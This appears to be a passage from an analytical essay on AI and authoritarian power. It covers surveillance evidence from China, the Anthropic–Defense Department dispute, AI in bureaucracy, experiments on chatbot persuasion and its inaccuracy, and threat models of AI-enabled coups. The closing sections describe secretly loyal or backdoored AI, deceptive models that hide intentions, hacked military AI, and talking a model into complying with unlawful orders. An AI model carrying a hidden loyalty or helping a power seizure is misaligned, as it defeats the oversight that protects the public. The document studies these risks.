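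Better evidence about control comes from China. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helped local authorities there prevent unrest. They combined records of almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 with data on 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020. Local authorities bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest in their area.

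The researchers used the weather to test whether the purchases reduced protest, because weather affects whether people protest but does not depend on local politics. Weather that usually favoured protest led to less of it in places that had already invested heavily in the technology than elsewhere. The companies also benefited, making about 49 percent more software products in the two years after winning a contract than in the two years before.

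Places that bought facial recognition may also have tightened control in other ways, such as hiring more police. News reports miss some protests, perhaps most often where censorship is strict. Even so, the study is the strongest evidence so far that AI can help a sitting government suppress opposition. It covers a state with few legal limits on surveillance, so the effect could be smaller where courts and newspapers are independent.

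### Anthropic and the Defense Department

A government that relies on AI depends on its suppliers, which can refuse to cooperate. US intelligence and defence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were only contractual, because Anthropic could not enforce them technically or directly see how the department used its models.

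In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, and that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Rozenshtein's argument has the same basis. A promise to act lawfully does not rule out practices that legislators left legal because they were impractical. O'Keefe describes a system that could search for crimes by combining purchased data, security camera footage and mortgage applications, all of which the government had obtained legally.

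The government answered that elected leaders and their appointees, not a company, should decide how the military operates. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had other suppliers who would never hold "any veto power" over it. He gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage or tamper with their products. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to provide Claude without the restrictions. Two days later Amodei publicly refused.

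| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 February | Trump tells all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth bars defence contractors from doing business with it |
| 3 March | Hegseth formally designates Anthropic a supply chain risk |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks these measures |
| 8 April | An appeals court in Washington refuses to suspend a parallel designation under another law |
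| 27 August | Lin rules for Anthropic on most of its claims |
| 25 September | The appeals court upholds the parallel designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | Anthropic asks the appeals court to reconsider |
| 18 November | The government opposes the request |

In her March ruling, Lin called it "Orwellian" to brand an American company a potential adversary in this way (SiliconANGLE, *Appeals court rejects Anthropic’s bid to block Pentagon blacklisting*, 2026). In August she found that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it and had given the company no chance to respond first. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody fully understands.

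The appeals court was interpreting a different law from the one in Lin's case, which covers sabotage or subversion by "an adversary". The law before the appeals court covers "any person" who might "manipulate" a product, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that training Claude not to do certain tasks counts as manipulating it. The majority had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions, but ruled that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

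As of 20 November, the full appeals court had not decided whether to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile the department can keep removing Claude from its own systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but the September ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

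The courts moved faster than they had in the wiretapping cases. Lin blocked the punishment 27 days after Trump announced it. But no court could make the department keep using Claude, and MeriTalk (2026) reports that the department had completed about two-thirds of its move to other systems by June. One supplier's refusal does little to restrain a government that can buy a similar product elsewhere. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports that Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business because of the dispute, so other suppliers have reason to be more accommodating.

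There is also a good argument against relying on suppliers to restrain governments. Anthropic is unelected, and a company able to block abuses could also block legitimate military action. Anthropic's two restrictions covered matters that Congress could have settled by law.

### Can AI do a bureaucracy's work?

Rozenshtein and the DOGE enthusiasts have opposite hopes for AI, but both expect it to carry out a leader's wishes far more faithfully than officials do. Farrell and Shalizi think this expectation rests on a mistaken picture of bureaucracy as a chain of command in which some orders get lost on the way down. They are responding partly to Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), who warn that AI systems capable enough to replace human officials could make the state despotic, or so weak compared with private groups using AI that people stop regarding it as legitimate.

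Much of an agency's work consists of balancing goals that can't be measured on the same scale. In the 1930s, the American agency that created public jobs had to choose between projects that would stimulate the economy and projects that would help the unemployed immediately. An AI system can maximise a number, but no calculation shows how much of one goal is worth giving up for the other. Officials at every level settle such questions by bargaining, often with colleagues in other departments and without instructions from above. If the president has no view on the matter, following an AI system's answer would mean accepting a political choice that no person had made.

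Officials also learn from cases that do not fit the rules. An official who meets an unusual applicant can ask what a rule is for. Farrell and Shalizi argue that AI models, which developers train to perform well on average, may misjudge unusual cases with great confidence. Officials can also learn to deceive an AI supervisor. In China, provincial officials whose careers depended on economic growth found ways to inflate the statistics. If their superiors begin to rely on AI summaries, the officials can write documents designed to produce flattering ones.

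Kuran's model would predict a further problem for dictators, because repression makes people hide their opinions. A system trained on what people openly say and do will contain little information about how they would behave if they stopped being afraid. Farrell and Shalizi expect a bureaucracy that uses AI to be less controllable than critics fear or enthusiasts hope.

The political part of this argument is stronger than the technical part. Models keep getting better at long and unfamiliar tasks, but better models won't settle how an agency should weigh jobs against growth. However, the argument mainly shows that AI would govern badly, and a government doesn't have to govern well to misuse power. It must balance many goals to run a fair welfare system, but not to list everyone who attended a protest. The Chinese evidence suggests that facial recognition is already useful for this kind of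 work.

### Better decisions or more paper?

The legal scholar Nick Caputo is more hopeful. He believes AI could improve how agencies gather information, reason and remember, and could make their decisions easier for outsiders to understand. Broughel (2026), in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One*, objects that the main problem is officials' incentives. An agency that has already decided what it wants could use AI to write a longer and more impressive justification.

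Broughel's example is the process for making federal regulations. An agency must publish its proposal, invite comments and consider them, and a court may strike down the rule if the agency ignores an important comment. Writing a good comment used to take expertise and often a lawyer's time. This requirement excluded many people and favoured large companies, but it also gave officials a rough sign that a commenter had something at stake and something worth saying. AI removes that sign by letting people produce expert-sounding comments with almost no effort or expense. The process was already vulnerable. New York's attorney general found that nearly 18 million of the 22 million comments on a 2017 proposal about internet regulation were fake. If agencies respond by ignoring comments in general, people with real knowledge will stop writing them.

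Caputo replies that Congress, courts and the public could use AI to examine what agencies do. The Anthropic case gives both of them some support. The government's entire rationale was a four-page memorandum, written after two of the three actions it defended. AI could have written a much longer one in an afternoon. But Lin also looked at how officials had behaved. They had considered declaring Anthropic essential to national security a few days before calling it a threat, and they continued to negotiate with it afterwards. A longer memorandum would not have hidden this from a court that had the emails. For Caputo's proposal to work, Congress, courts and the public would need access to such records as well as good AI.

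With that access, faster government could strengthen checks as well as rulers. In the model of an abuser racing a check, AI used by auditors and judges would shorten C, the time the check needs to respond. The Qing emperors gave up on petitions because their officials could not handle so many. AI could read them all, but it might overlook the most valuable ones. Farrell and Shalizi cite the political scientist Daniel Berliner, who warns that AI is good at grouping similar public comments but poor at spotting new problems.

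Most government work doesn't involve suppressing anyone, and delaying it protects nobody. A disabled person who waits months for a benefit gains no freedom from the delay. Rozenshtein himself wants governments to use AI for faster service and less biased decisions, and *AI in Government*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's website, argues that a different administration could use DOGE's technology for the public's benefit. The same software could serve either of two groups of reformers who sound alike but whom Farrell's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE* (2026) distinguishes. One group wants officials to respond more closely to the people at the top, and the other wants to give officials more freedom to respond to the public.

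### The power to write the draft

Even a leader who wants obedience from AI may end up depending on it. Niu compares this with the Ming dynasty, whose founder abolished the post of chief minister in 1380 to keep all executive power for himself. No emperor could deal with every report from the provinces, so officials called Grand Secretaries began attaching a slip of paper with a proposed reply to each one. The emperor could approve the proposal in red ink or write his own. Rejecting a proposal took longer than approving it, because the emperor had to go back to the evidence and work out a better answer. Niu argues that emperors therefore usually adopted the proposed reply.

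AI that drafts decisions would create the same temptation. An official who overrides the system and is wrong will get the blame, while one who follows it can blame the system. On this view, Rozenshtein's oracle would extend the president's will, but some power would also pass to the people who trained the model, chose its sources and wrote its instructions.

Ming history also suggests that the power to draft has limits. Zhang Juzheng, the most powerful Grand Secretary, largely ran the government for ten years while the Wanli Emperor was young. After Zhang died in 1582, the emperor stripped him of his honours and confiscated his family's property. A ruler who has let a subordinate govern can sometimes take the power back, though Wanli did so only after Zhang had died.

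Niu also looked for modern evidence that smooth administration can hide failures, using data on ten rich democracies from 2016 to 2024. When a country's score for online government services rose by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the chance that a public database recorded any AI incident there the next year fell by about 10 percentage points. The estimate is very imprecise, with a standard error half its size. Niu calls the analysis a plausibility probe and accepts that better-run countries may simply have fewer failures. The database also includes incidents at private companies, which a government's internal procedures could hardly conceal. Niu relies much less on these figures than on the Ming court and on research showing that people tend to accept automated advice.

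Governments are aware of the danger of relying on an AI model when someone else decides how it behaves. An appeals court thought the Defense Department could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the department considered necessary. If the department replaces Claude with another company's model, it will still depend on that company's decisions about how the model behaves.

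## Does AI make it easier to persuade a population?

Hundreds of millions of people now talk to chatbots every week, so whoever decides how an AI model behaves influences what the public hears. Canvassers, unlike a radio broadcast, can answer each person's objections, but a campaign needs one for every conversation. They also cost money and can refuse to argue for a cause they dislike. Chatbots remove most of this friction. They are also now more persuasive than skilled humans in typed conversations, although changing one person's mind in one conversation falls far short of changing a population's.

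### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

The best evidence comes from four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports the results. The researchers preregistered the experiments, publishing their plans before collecting the data, and 6,923 people took part in 18,978 conversations.

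In the first three experiments, each participant rated a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged messages about it with either a person or an AI model, and then rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

The researchers tried hard to find people who were more persuasive than the AI. They began with 132 members of the public, then ran a four-round tournament among 1,154 others and kept the best 87. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Finally, they hired 19 professional canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations each in their careers.

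| Human persuaders | Change in opinion compared with the control group | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in the tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points | 4.1 points |

The AI models changed opinions by about 13 points. After the researchers accounted for chance, none of the 275 people in the first two experiments matched the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed a proposal, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group.

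The conditions favored the AI in some ways. Everyone had to type, while canvassers normally speak to people. The software blocked copying and pasting, so the humans couldn't use prepared answers. All the persuaders were strangers to the participants, and a friend or family doctor might do better than any of them.

### Speed and the number of claims

The AI's messages averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the elite debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tested whether these differences explained the result, first by improving the humans and then by slowing down the AI.

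Forty-three of the debaters were given two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI, see how far each of their earlier conversations had changed someone's opinion, and find out what the AI would have said in their place. Afterwards they made about 54 percent more factual claims per conversation, but their effect on opinion rose by only 1 point, which could easily be chance.

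The researchers then limited the AI to human speed and length by having it write messages of about 50 words and wait about 92 seconds before sending each one. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero, with a margin of error of less than 2 points. Human typing speed is an incidental friction on persuasion that AI removes.

The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89 percent of the variation in persuasiveness. But the experiment limited speed and length together, so it can't separate their effects. Long, rapid messages might also work by giving people less chance to think of objections.

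More information may not always make chatbots more persuasive. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) told some chatbots to argue with facts and evidence and others simply to be persuasive. On average, the instruction to use facts and evidence worked no better. It helped Claude Sonnet 4.5 but cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 points to 11.0. Conversations that relied heavily on named sources and statistics were no more persuasive than others, while those that urged people to take a specific action, such as signing a petition, were much more persuasive.

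These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies measured different things. A chatbot can make many claims without citing a source for any of them. The number of claims may explain why AI is more persuasive than people without explaining why one chatbot is more persuasive than another.

### Comparing chatbots with campaign ads

The same study compared seven models with real campaign ads, using 19,145 American participants. Chatbots arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for cheaper in-state college tuition raised the share of people who supported the policy by 20.3 percentage points on average, and an ad raised it by 13.5. These figures aren't directly comparable with Hackenburg's, which are based on ratings from 0 to 100. A year earlier, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, had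 found that older Claude models did about as well as ads.

In a second experiment in November 2025, Chen and colleagues assigned each chatbot to argue against the participant's existing view.

| Model | Average effect |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 15.6 points |
| Gemini 3 | 14.7 points |
| Grok 4 | 11.8 points |

The estimates are imprecise, but the ranking was the same for both policies tested. Companies have since released newer models. The chatbots also argued for whichever side the researchers chose, with only one recorded exception across the two experiments, when Claude discussed both sides instead. Unlike a campaign that relies on volunteers, one that uses chatbots does not have to find people who agree with it. However, these were mainstream policy positions, and a model might refuse to argue for something more extreme.

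Persuading people about candidates is harder than persuading them about policies, because voters have usually heard a lot about the candidates already. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues*, ran experiments during the 2024 presidential election in the United States and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. An AI model argued for one of the two leading candidates, and conversations of only three to five rounds changed people's preferences by more than video ads typically do. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so they may have been more guarded than voters would be with a chatbot that hid its purpose. But unlike most voters, they had agreed to listen, which may have made them easier to persuade.

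### Training, personal data and accuracy

The evidence so far suggests that personal information makes AI only slightly more persuasive, though many people fear that AI will exploit what it knows about each person. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 people in Britain, covering 707 political issues. Giving a model personal information, such as someone's age, politics and reasons for their opinion, added only 0.43 points to its persuasive effect.

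Conversation mattered much more. Talking with GPT-4o was 41 percent more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) also found that tailoring a message to the reader adds little, but they found no clear benefit from interaction. Their experiments were smaller in scope, and the later comparisons with ads fit the larger study better.

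The training a company gives its model after the model first learns from text also made a large difference. Two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points, while the 2025 experiments suggest that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds only about 1.6 points.

A persuasive chatbot doesn't have to be large or expensive. The researchers took a small chatbot that can run on a laptop and trained a second model to predict which replies would change people's minds. At each turn, the chatbot wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one the second model predicted would be most persuasive. This raised the chatbot's effect from about 6 points to 9, as much as a version of GPT-4o achieved. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026) also made a small model more persuasive by training it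 directly on persuasive arguments.

More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. When the researchers told the newer version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions changed opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, and about 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16 percent across all the conversations.

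The false claims do not seem to have been what persuaded people. Telling a model to invent information made it slightly less accurate but no more persuasive, so the errors look like a by-product of making so many claims. But in the 2026 experiments, the share of false claims in a conversation had almost no relation to whether participants thought their partner had lied, so voters' own scepticism is a weak check on a dishonest chatbot. If the claims are accurate, however, the same technology could leave people better informed, and it could help a small charity or protest group compete with richer opponents.

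### Do the effects last?

Changing people's opinions matters less if they don't act on them, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. After a conversation with a canvasser or with Claude Opus 4.6, participants could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence compared with a control group, and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

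The AI was more than three times as effective as professionals working for a familiar cause. But giving away part of a £1 bonus is a small sacrifice, so we can't infer from this result whether a chatbot could persuade someone to inform on a neighbour or risk arrest at a protest.

In September 2026, about four and a half months after the donation experiment, the researchers contacted the participants again and gave them another £1 and the same choice. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on this second donation.

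Changes in opinion lasted a little better, but most of the effect still faded. The researchers questioned 2,782 people from the first three experiments again, a median of 10 months after their conversations. In this group, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not preregistered this follow-up, but the decline is far too large for a different method of analysis to remove it. Earlier studies with shorter follow-ups found the same pattern.

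| Study | Time since the conversation | Share of the effect remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Lin and colleagues, 2025 | More than a month | About a third |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 10 months | About 15% |

It is impressive that a 14-minute conversation with a stranger still has an effect ten months later, but a ruler who wants lasting support would need more than one conversation. Nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations would keep the effect at its original level, increase it or bore people.

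### From one conversation to a population

All of these experiments paid people to talk to a chatbot about politics. To find out how many would do so unpaid, Chen and colleagues bought ads on Meta's social media platforms in 2025. One campaign cost $3.68 per conversation, of which about 5 cents was for the AI's computing. Nearly all the rest went on ads to find people willing to talk, an expense that AI had not reduced.

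A second campaign offered people $1 to take part. Of the 8,253 people who saw the ad, 73 (less than 1 percent) wrote at least two messages in a conversation. At that rate, showing the ad to 130 million American adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations. If these were as persuasive as those in the survey, they would win an estimated 57,000 votes.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with ordinary video ads. But they favoured the chatbot by assuming that chatbots would work as well in real life as in a survey, while ads would work only 1 percent as well. That 1 percent was the lowest estimate from any of the 12 experts they consulted. The experts' median estimate was 14 percent, which would lower the cost with ads to about $7 per voter.

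A simple calculation shows how an impressive effect per conversation can shrink across a country. The number of voters a chatbot moves is roughly

N × r × e × k × (1 − o)

where N is the number of voters, r is the share who talk to it, e is the share of those it persuades, k is the share of the effect left on election day, and o is the share that opposing messages cancel out. The table applies this to an imaginary country with 100 million voters. The values of e and k come from the 2026 follow-up, and a reach of 1 percent is close to what the Meta ads achieved. The other numbers are invented.

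| | Campaign chatbot, 10 months before the election | Campaign chatbot, just before the election | One assistant that half the country uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who talk to it | 1 million | 1 million | 50 million |
| People it persuades at first (12.9%) | 129,000 | 129,000 | 6.45 million |
| Share of the effect remaining | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Share that opposing messages cancel | Half | Half | None |
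| Voters moved | About 9,700 | About 64,500 | About 6.45 million |

Even these totals are probably too high. They are calculated as if a 12.9-point change in people's average rating of a policy meant that 12.9 percent of them had changed their vote. The last column also depends on people returning to the assistant often enough to stop the effect from fading.

A campaign could win a very close election with 64,500 votes, but it would have persuaded less than 0.1 percent of voters. Doubling the chatbot's persuasiveness in the first column would add only another 9,700 votes. The total in the last column is hundreds of times larger because the assistant reaches far more people and faces no opposition.

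Hackenburg and colleagues identify similar barriers. Social media and messaging companies can require users to prove who they are, which may keep chatbots from reaching the people they are meant to persuade. Most people have little time for politics and already hold opinions about it. People might also learn to dismiss arguments they recognise as coming from AI, though so far labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive.

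### AI ads in the 2026 midterms

The US midterm elections in November 2026 were the first in which campaigns used AI-generated ads on a large scale. According to *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026), campaigns spent more than 3,000 times as much promoting these ads as in the 2024 elections. More than 90 percent of the money supported Republicans.

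The figure comes from the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising. In Salon's *We’ve tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (2026), the group reports that some of the ads were realistic fakes of politicians, while others used AI only to improve the pictures. The group may have missed many more, because most of the ads it found carried no label. NDTV's *AI-Generated Political Ads Flood US Midterms, Raising Deepfake Concerns* (2026) reports that only 27 percent had a disclaimer in October.

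The spending shows that campaigns wanted to use AI, but not that it won them votes. Campaigns might have spent much of the $187 million on conventional ads if AI hadn't been available. The clearest benefit to campaigns was cheaper production. One ad maker said a scene that used to cost $2 million to film now costs about $200,000, according to IBTimes UK's *$137M AI Ad Deluge Hits US Midterms* (2026).

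Political strategists and analysts thought the AI-generated ads had not changed many votes, according to NHPR's *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (2026). Many of the Republicans the ads supported lost. James Talarico, a Democrat and one of the most frequent targets of deepfakes, won the Senate race in Texas. This is weak evidence too, because those Republicans may have lost for other reasons and might have done worse without the ads.

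A video can't respond to a viewer's objections, so the ads are a poor test of how well chatbots can persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI for two-way text conversations, but nobody has shown how many votes those conversations changed.

### One supplier for every conversation

A company whose chatbot people already use doesn't have to buy ads to start a conversation with them. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports a survey before the midterms in which one in five American voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. About twice as many had already received election information from an AI search summary, though only 1 percent called AI their most credible source. The left-wing group Run for Something has built a tool that tracks what AI models tell people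 about candidates and suggests ways to change it.

AI suppliers would still have influence even if every campaign had equal access to AI. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that if both sides rely on the same company's model, the company can favor one side by deciding which positions the model will argue for. A ruler who controlled every chatbot in a country would have the same power, and could combine the persuasiveness of conversation with the kind of monopoly that made Nazi radio effective.

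The essay *Risks from AI persuasion* describes how such control might overcome fading effects. An assistant that gives good advice on everyday matters could earn people's trust on questions where they can't check the answer. It would not need to change anyone's mind permanently, as long as people came back before the effect wore off. The essay suggests that, at the extreme, this could lead to a stable authoritarian government. The scenario is speculative, since experiments have measured the effects of brief conversations, not years with a trusted assistant. But it describes the conditions in the last column of the table.

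A ruler who used chatbots to persuade a population would face some obstacles. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased. A chatbot that constantly praised the government might therefore lose people's trust, much as heavy-handed propaganda did in Huang's experiment. The ruler would also have to keep out rival models, including ones small enough to run on a laptop.

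But models that run on a laptop would help only people who went looking for another opinion. The ruler's chatbot could also help the ruler without arguing for anything. For instance, if it left out news of a protest, people who privately opposed the government would be less likely to discover how many others agreed with them.

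## Could a small group rule without others' cooperation?

A ruler with instant news and brilliant propaganda still needs people to drive the tanks, guard the prisons and keep the electricity on. Faster news gives those people less time to decide whether to cooperate, and better propaganda makes them more likely to agree, but they can still refuse. If machines did this work, refusal would no longer constrain the ruler.

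### When people refused, and when they didn't

In East Germany, officials who would not use force helped bring down a dictatorship. Protests in Leipzig grew out of prayers for peace at St Nicholas Church, and from 4 September 1989 people marched through the city on Mondays. For the march on 9 October, the government assembled about 8,000 police, soldiers and factory militiamen, though some militiamen refused to turn out. About 70,000 people marched. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting local party leader, telephoned Berlin for instructions. Egon Krenz, a member of the national leadership, promised to return the call, but Hackenberg ordered the police to hold back before Krenz did. An even larger crowd marched a week later. The party removed its leader, Erich Honecker, within days, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

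Conscience was probably not the only reason the people on the scene didn't attack. The crowd was far bigger than the authorities had expected, and Soviet troops stayed in their barracks. But whatever their motives, the people on the scene could choose not to attack, and the government in Berlin had no one else to clear the streets that evening.

People often cooperate even when they could safely refuse. On 13 July 1942, the commander of a German police battalion told his roughly 500 men that they were to shoot Jews in the Polish village of Józefów. He offered to excuse any of the older men who did not feel up to it, and about a dozen men stepped forward. More asked to stop as the day went on, but the battalion still shot about 1,500 people.

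Replacing those policemen with machines would have removed very little restraint on a ruler, but replacing the forces in Leipzig would have removed a great deal. Nobody can know in advance which kind of force a ruler has. That uncertainty also restrains rulers, because they can lose power if soldiers refuse an order.

### The argument that AI could replace them

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) give the fullest version of this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They start from the premise that even dictators rely on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. They then suppose that future AI will surpass the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, hacking and planning strategy, and will be able to control robots that do physical work. Such AI would be far more capable than the systems that existed when they published the paper in April 2025.

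The next premise is that a leader has to earn a soldier's loyalty, but whoever trains an AI system can decide whose orders it follows. Davidson and colleagues call a system "singularly loyal" if it openly serves one person or a small group. A system with a "secret loyalty" appears to serve its institution while working for someone else.

The argument's last premise is that a few people might have exclusive access to the most capable AI systems. If others had similar AI, they could use it to resist. A company's chief executive might demand unrestricted access on the grounds of productivity, for example, or a president might do so on the grounds of national security.

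One estimate of how large an AI workforce could be starts with the computing power that the biggest AI company might have by 2030, about 10²³ operations a second. Dividing this by estimates of what a human brain uses, which run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, gives between 1 million and 10 billion AI copies, if AI needs no more computing power than a brain. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours in a year, while an average American works about 1,800, so the copies would equal roughly 5 million to 50 billion human workers. About 20 million people work in research and development worldwide. The low estimate is a quarter of that number and the high one is 2,500 times it, so the calculation shows only that the workforce could be very large.

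Refusal could stop being an effective check on a ruler well before machines replaced everyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that holding a capital city takes 1,000 soldiers and the ruler has 2,000. The attempt fails if more than half of them refuse. If drones can do the work of 600 soldiers, the ruler needs only 400 people, so more than 80 percent must refuse. If drones can do the work of 900, more than 95 percent must refuse. At 1,000, the soldiers can stop the attempt only by fighting the drones.

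Machines need people to maintain them. If a ruler replaces 2,000 soldiers with drones that depend on 50 technicians, those technicians could stop the whole operation, and each has more leverage than any single soldier had. But the ruler can pay and watch 50 people much more easily than 2,000. La Boétie's tyrant needed about 6,600 people who profited from his rule, and AI might let a modern tyrant manage with far fewer.

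### Five routes to power

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to seize power with military AI, and also consider how AI could help with more familiar kinds of takeover.

| Route | What it requires | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| A leader openly orders military AI to take over | Widely used autonomous weapons that put the leader's orders above the law | Opponents can see how the weapons will behave and object |
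| Somebody activates a secret loyalty | Widely used autonomous weapons, with a loyalty that testers have missed | Testers may find it, even years later |
| Somebody hacks military AI | Widely used autonomous weapons, and much better hacking ability than the defenders have | Many different systems have to fail at once |
| Somebody secretly builds a private force | Exclusive access to AI that can design weapons, and robots and factories to make them | Factories are hard to hide |
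| Plotters use AI in an ordinary coup, or a leader uses it to remove checks gradually | Better strategy, persuasion or surveillance than opponents have | The plan still depends on some human cooperation |

The first route, which Tom Davidson describes in the AXRP podcast interview *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, needs no secrecy or technical trick. During a period of tension with China, an American president could insist that military robots obey the commander-in-chief, as drones already do. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be, but it has no rules for a robot army. Existing military AI follows instructions and leaves human operators to judge whether an order is legal. If robots replace those operators and nothing replaces their judgment, a president could acquire an obedient army without planning a coup.

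A company executive would more likely need the second route, secretly loyal AI. The executive could tell the company's AI to build this loyalty into the next generation of systems, and each generation could pass it on until some of the systems were designing or running weapons. Researchers have already trained models to hide their intentions, but Davidson and colleagues say that in 2025 this deception was basic, easy to discover and took a lot of technical work to insert. They expect it to become easier to insert and harder to discover once AI does most AI research, because fewer people will be watching.

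Coup plotters would not need to control the whole army. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. They succeeded because the rest of the army stood aside, as one would expect if coups are coordination games. Davidson argues that secretly controlling 10 percent of military AI could be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

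A group that takes the capital still has to govern. In the AXRP interview, Davidson mentions a military government in Ghana that handed back power because people throughout society were unhappy with how it ran the country. He thinks AI could weaken this restraint too, by replacing workers who go on strike. That would require automating much of an economy, a far bigger task than automating a few battalions.

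### Can machines do the work yet?

Software has advanced much faster than robots. AI can already do some of the work of canvassers and military analysts, and METR's findings suggest that it is speeding up research at Anthropic. AI companies are therefore probably closest to the situation Davidson and colleagues fear, in which executives can develop new systems without many employees knowing. But Anthropic still had staff for METR to question, and any of them could have exposed a plot.

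None of this evidence concerns soldiers or prison guards. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could cut this to less than $1. They accept that robots need significant technical progress before they can match people at every task. Until robots can do tasks such as searching a building, a ruler will still need people to do them, even if robots cost little to run.

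Armed forces also buy new equipment slowly. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, Hadshar agreed but was not reassured. She pointed out that the Manhattan Project took only four or five years, because its leaders feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. She worries that armies will adopt AI very slowly and then very quickly, without having learned how to vet it. That is possible, but only if generals fear a rival enough to abandon their usual caution.

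Another obstacle, which Davidson himself raises in the AXRP interview, is that a modern army would use hundreds of AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of equipment, rather than identical robot soldiers running one program. Contractors and officers who already worry about Chinese spies would inspect the designs. He doesn't know whether one company's AI could secretly keep control of all these systems. This would be much less of an obstacle for a president, who could openly demand obedience from every system.

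### Would the machines obey?

Developers could train AI systems to refuse unlawful orders, and Davidson and colleagues expect pressure for this, especially in military systems. These refusals could be more dependable than a human's, since an AI system has no family to fear for or promotion to hope for.

Soldiers vary, so a plotter who approaches a hundred officers risks meeting one who reports the plan. Copies of a single AI model are likely to respond alike, so a flaw that leads one to comply instead of refusing would probably affect them all. A plotter with private access to a copy could also try thousands of legal justifications until the model accepted one, without alerting anybody. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems may have less context than people and be easier to fool, for instance with false reports of a foreign attack.

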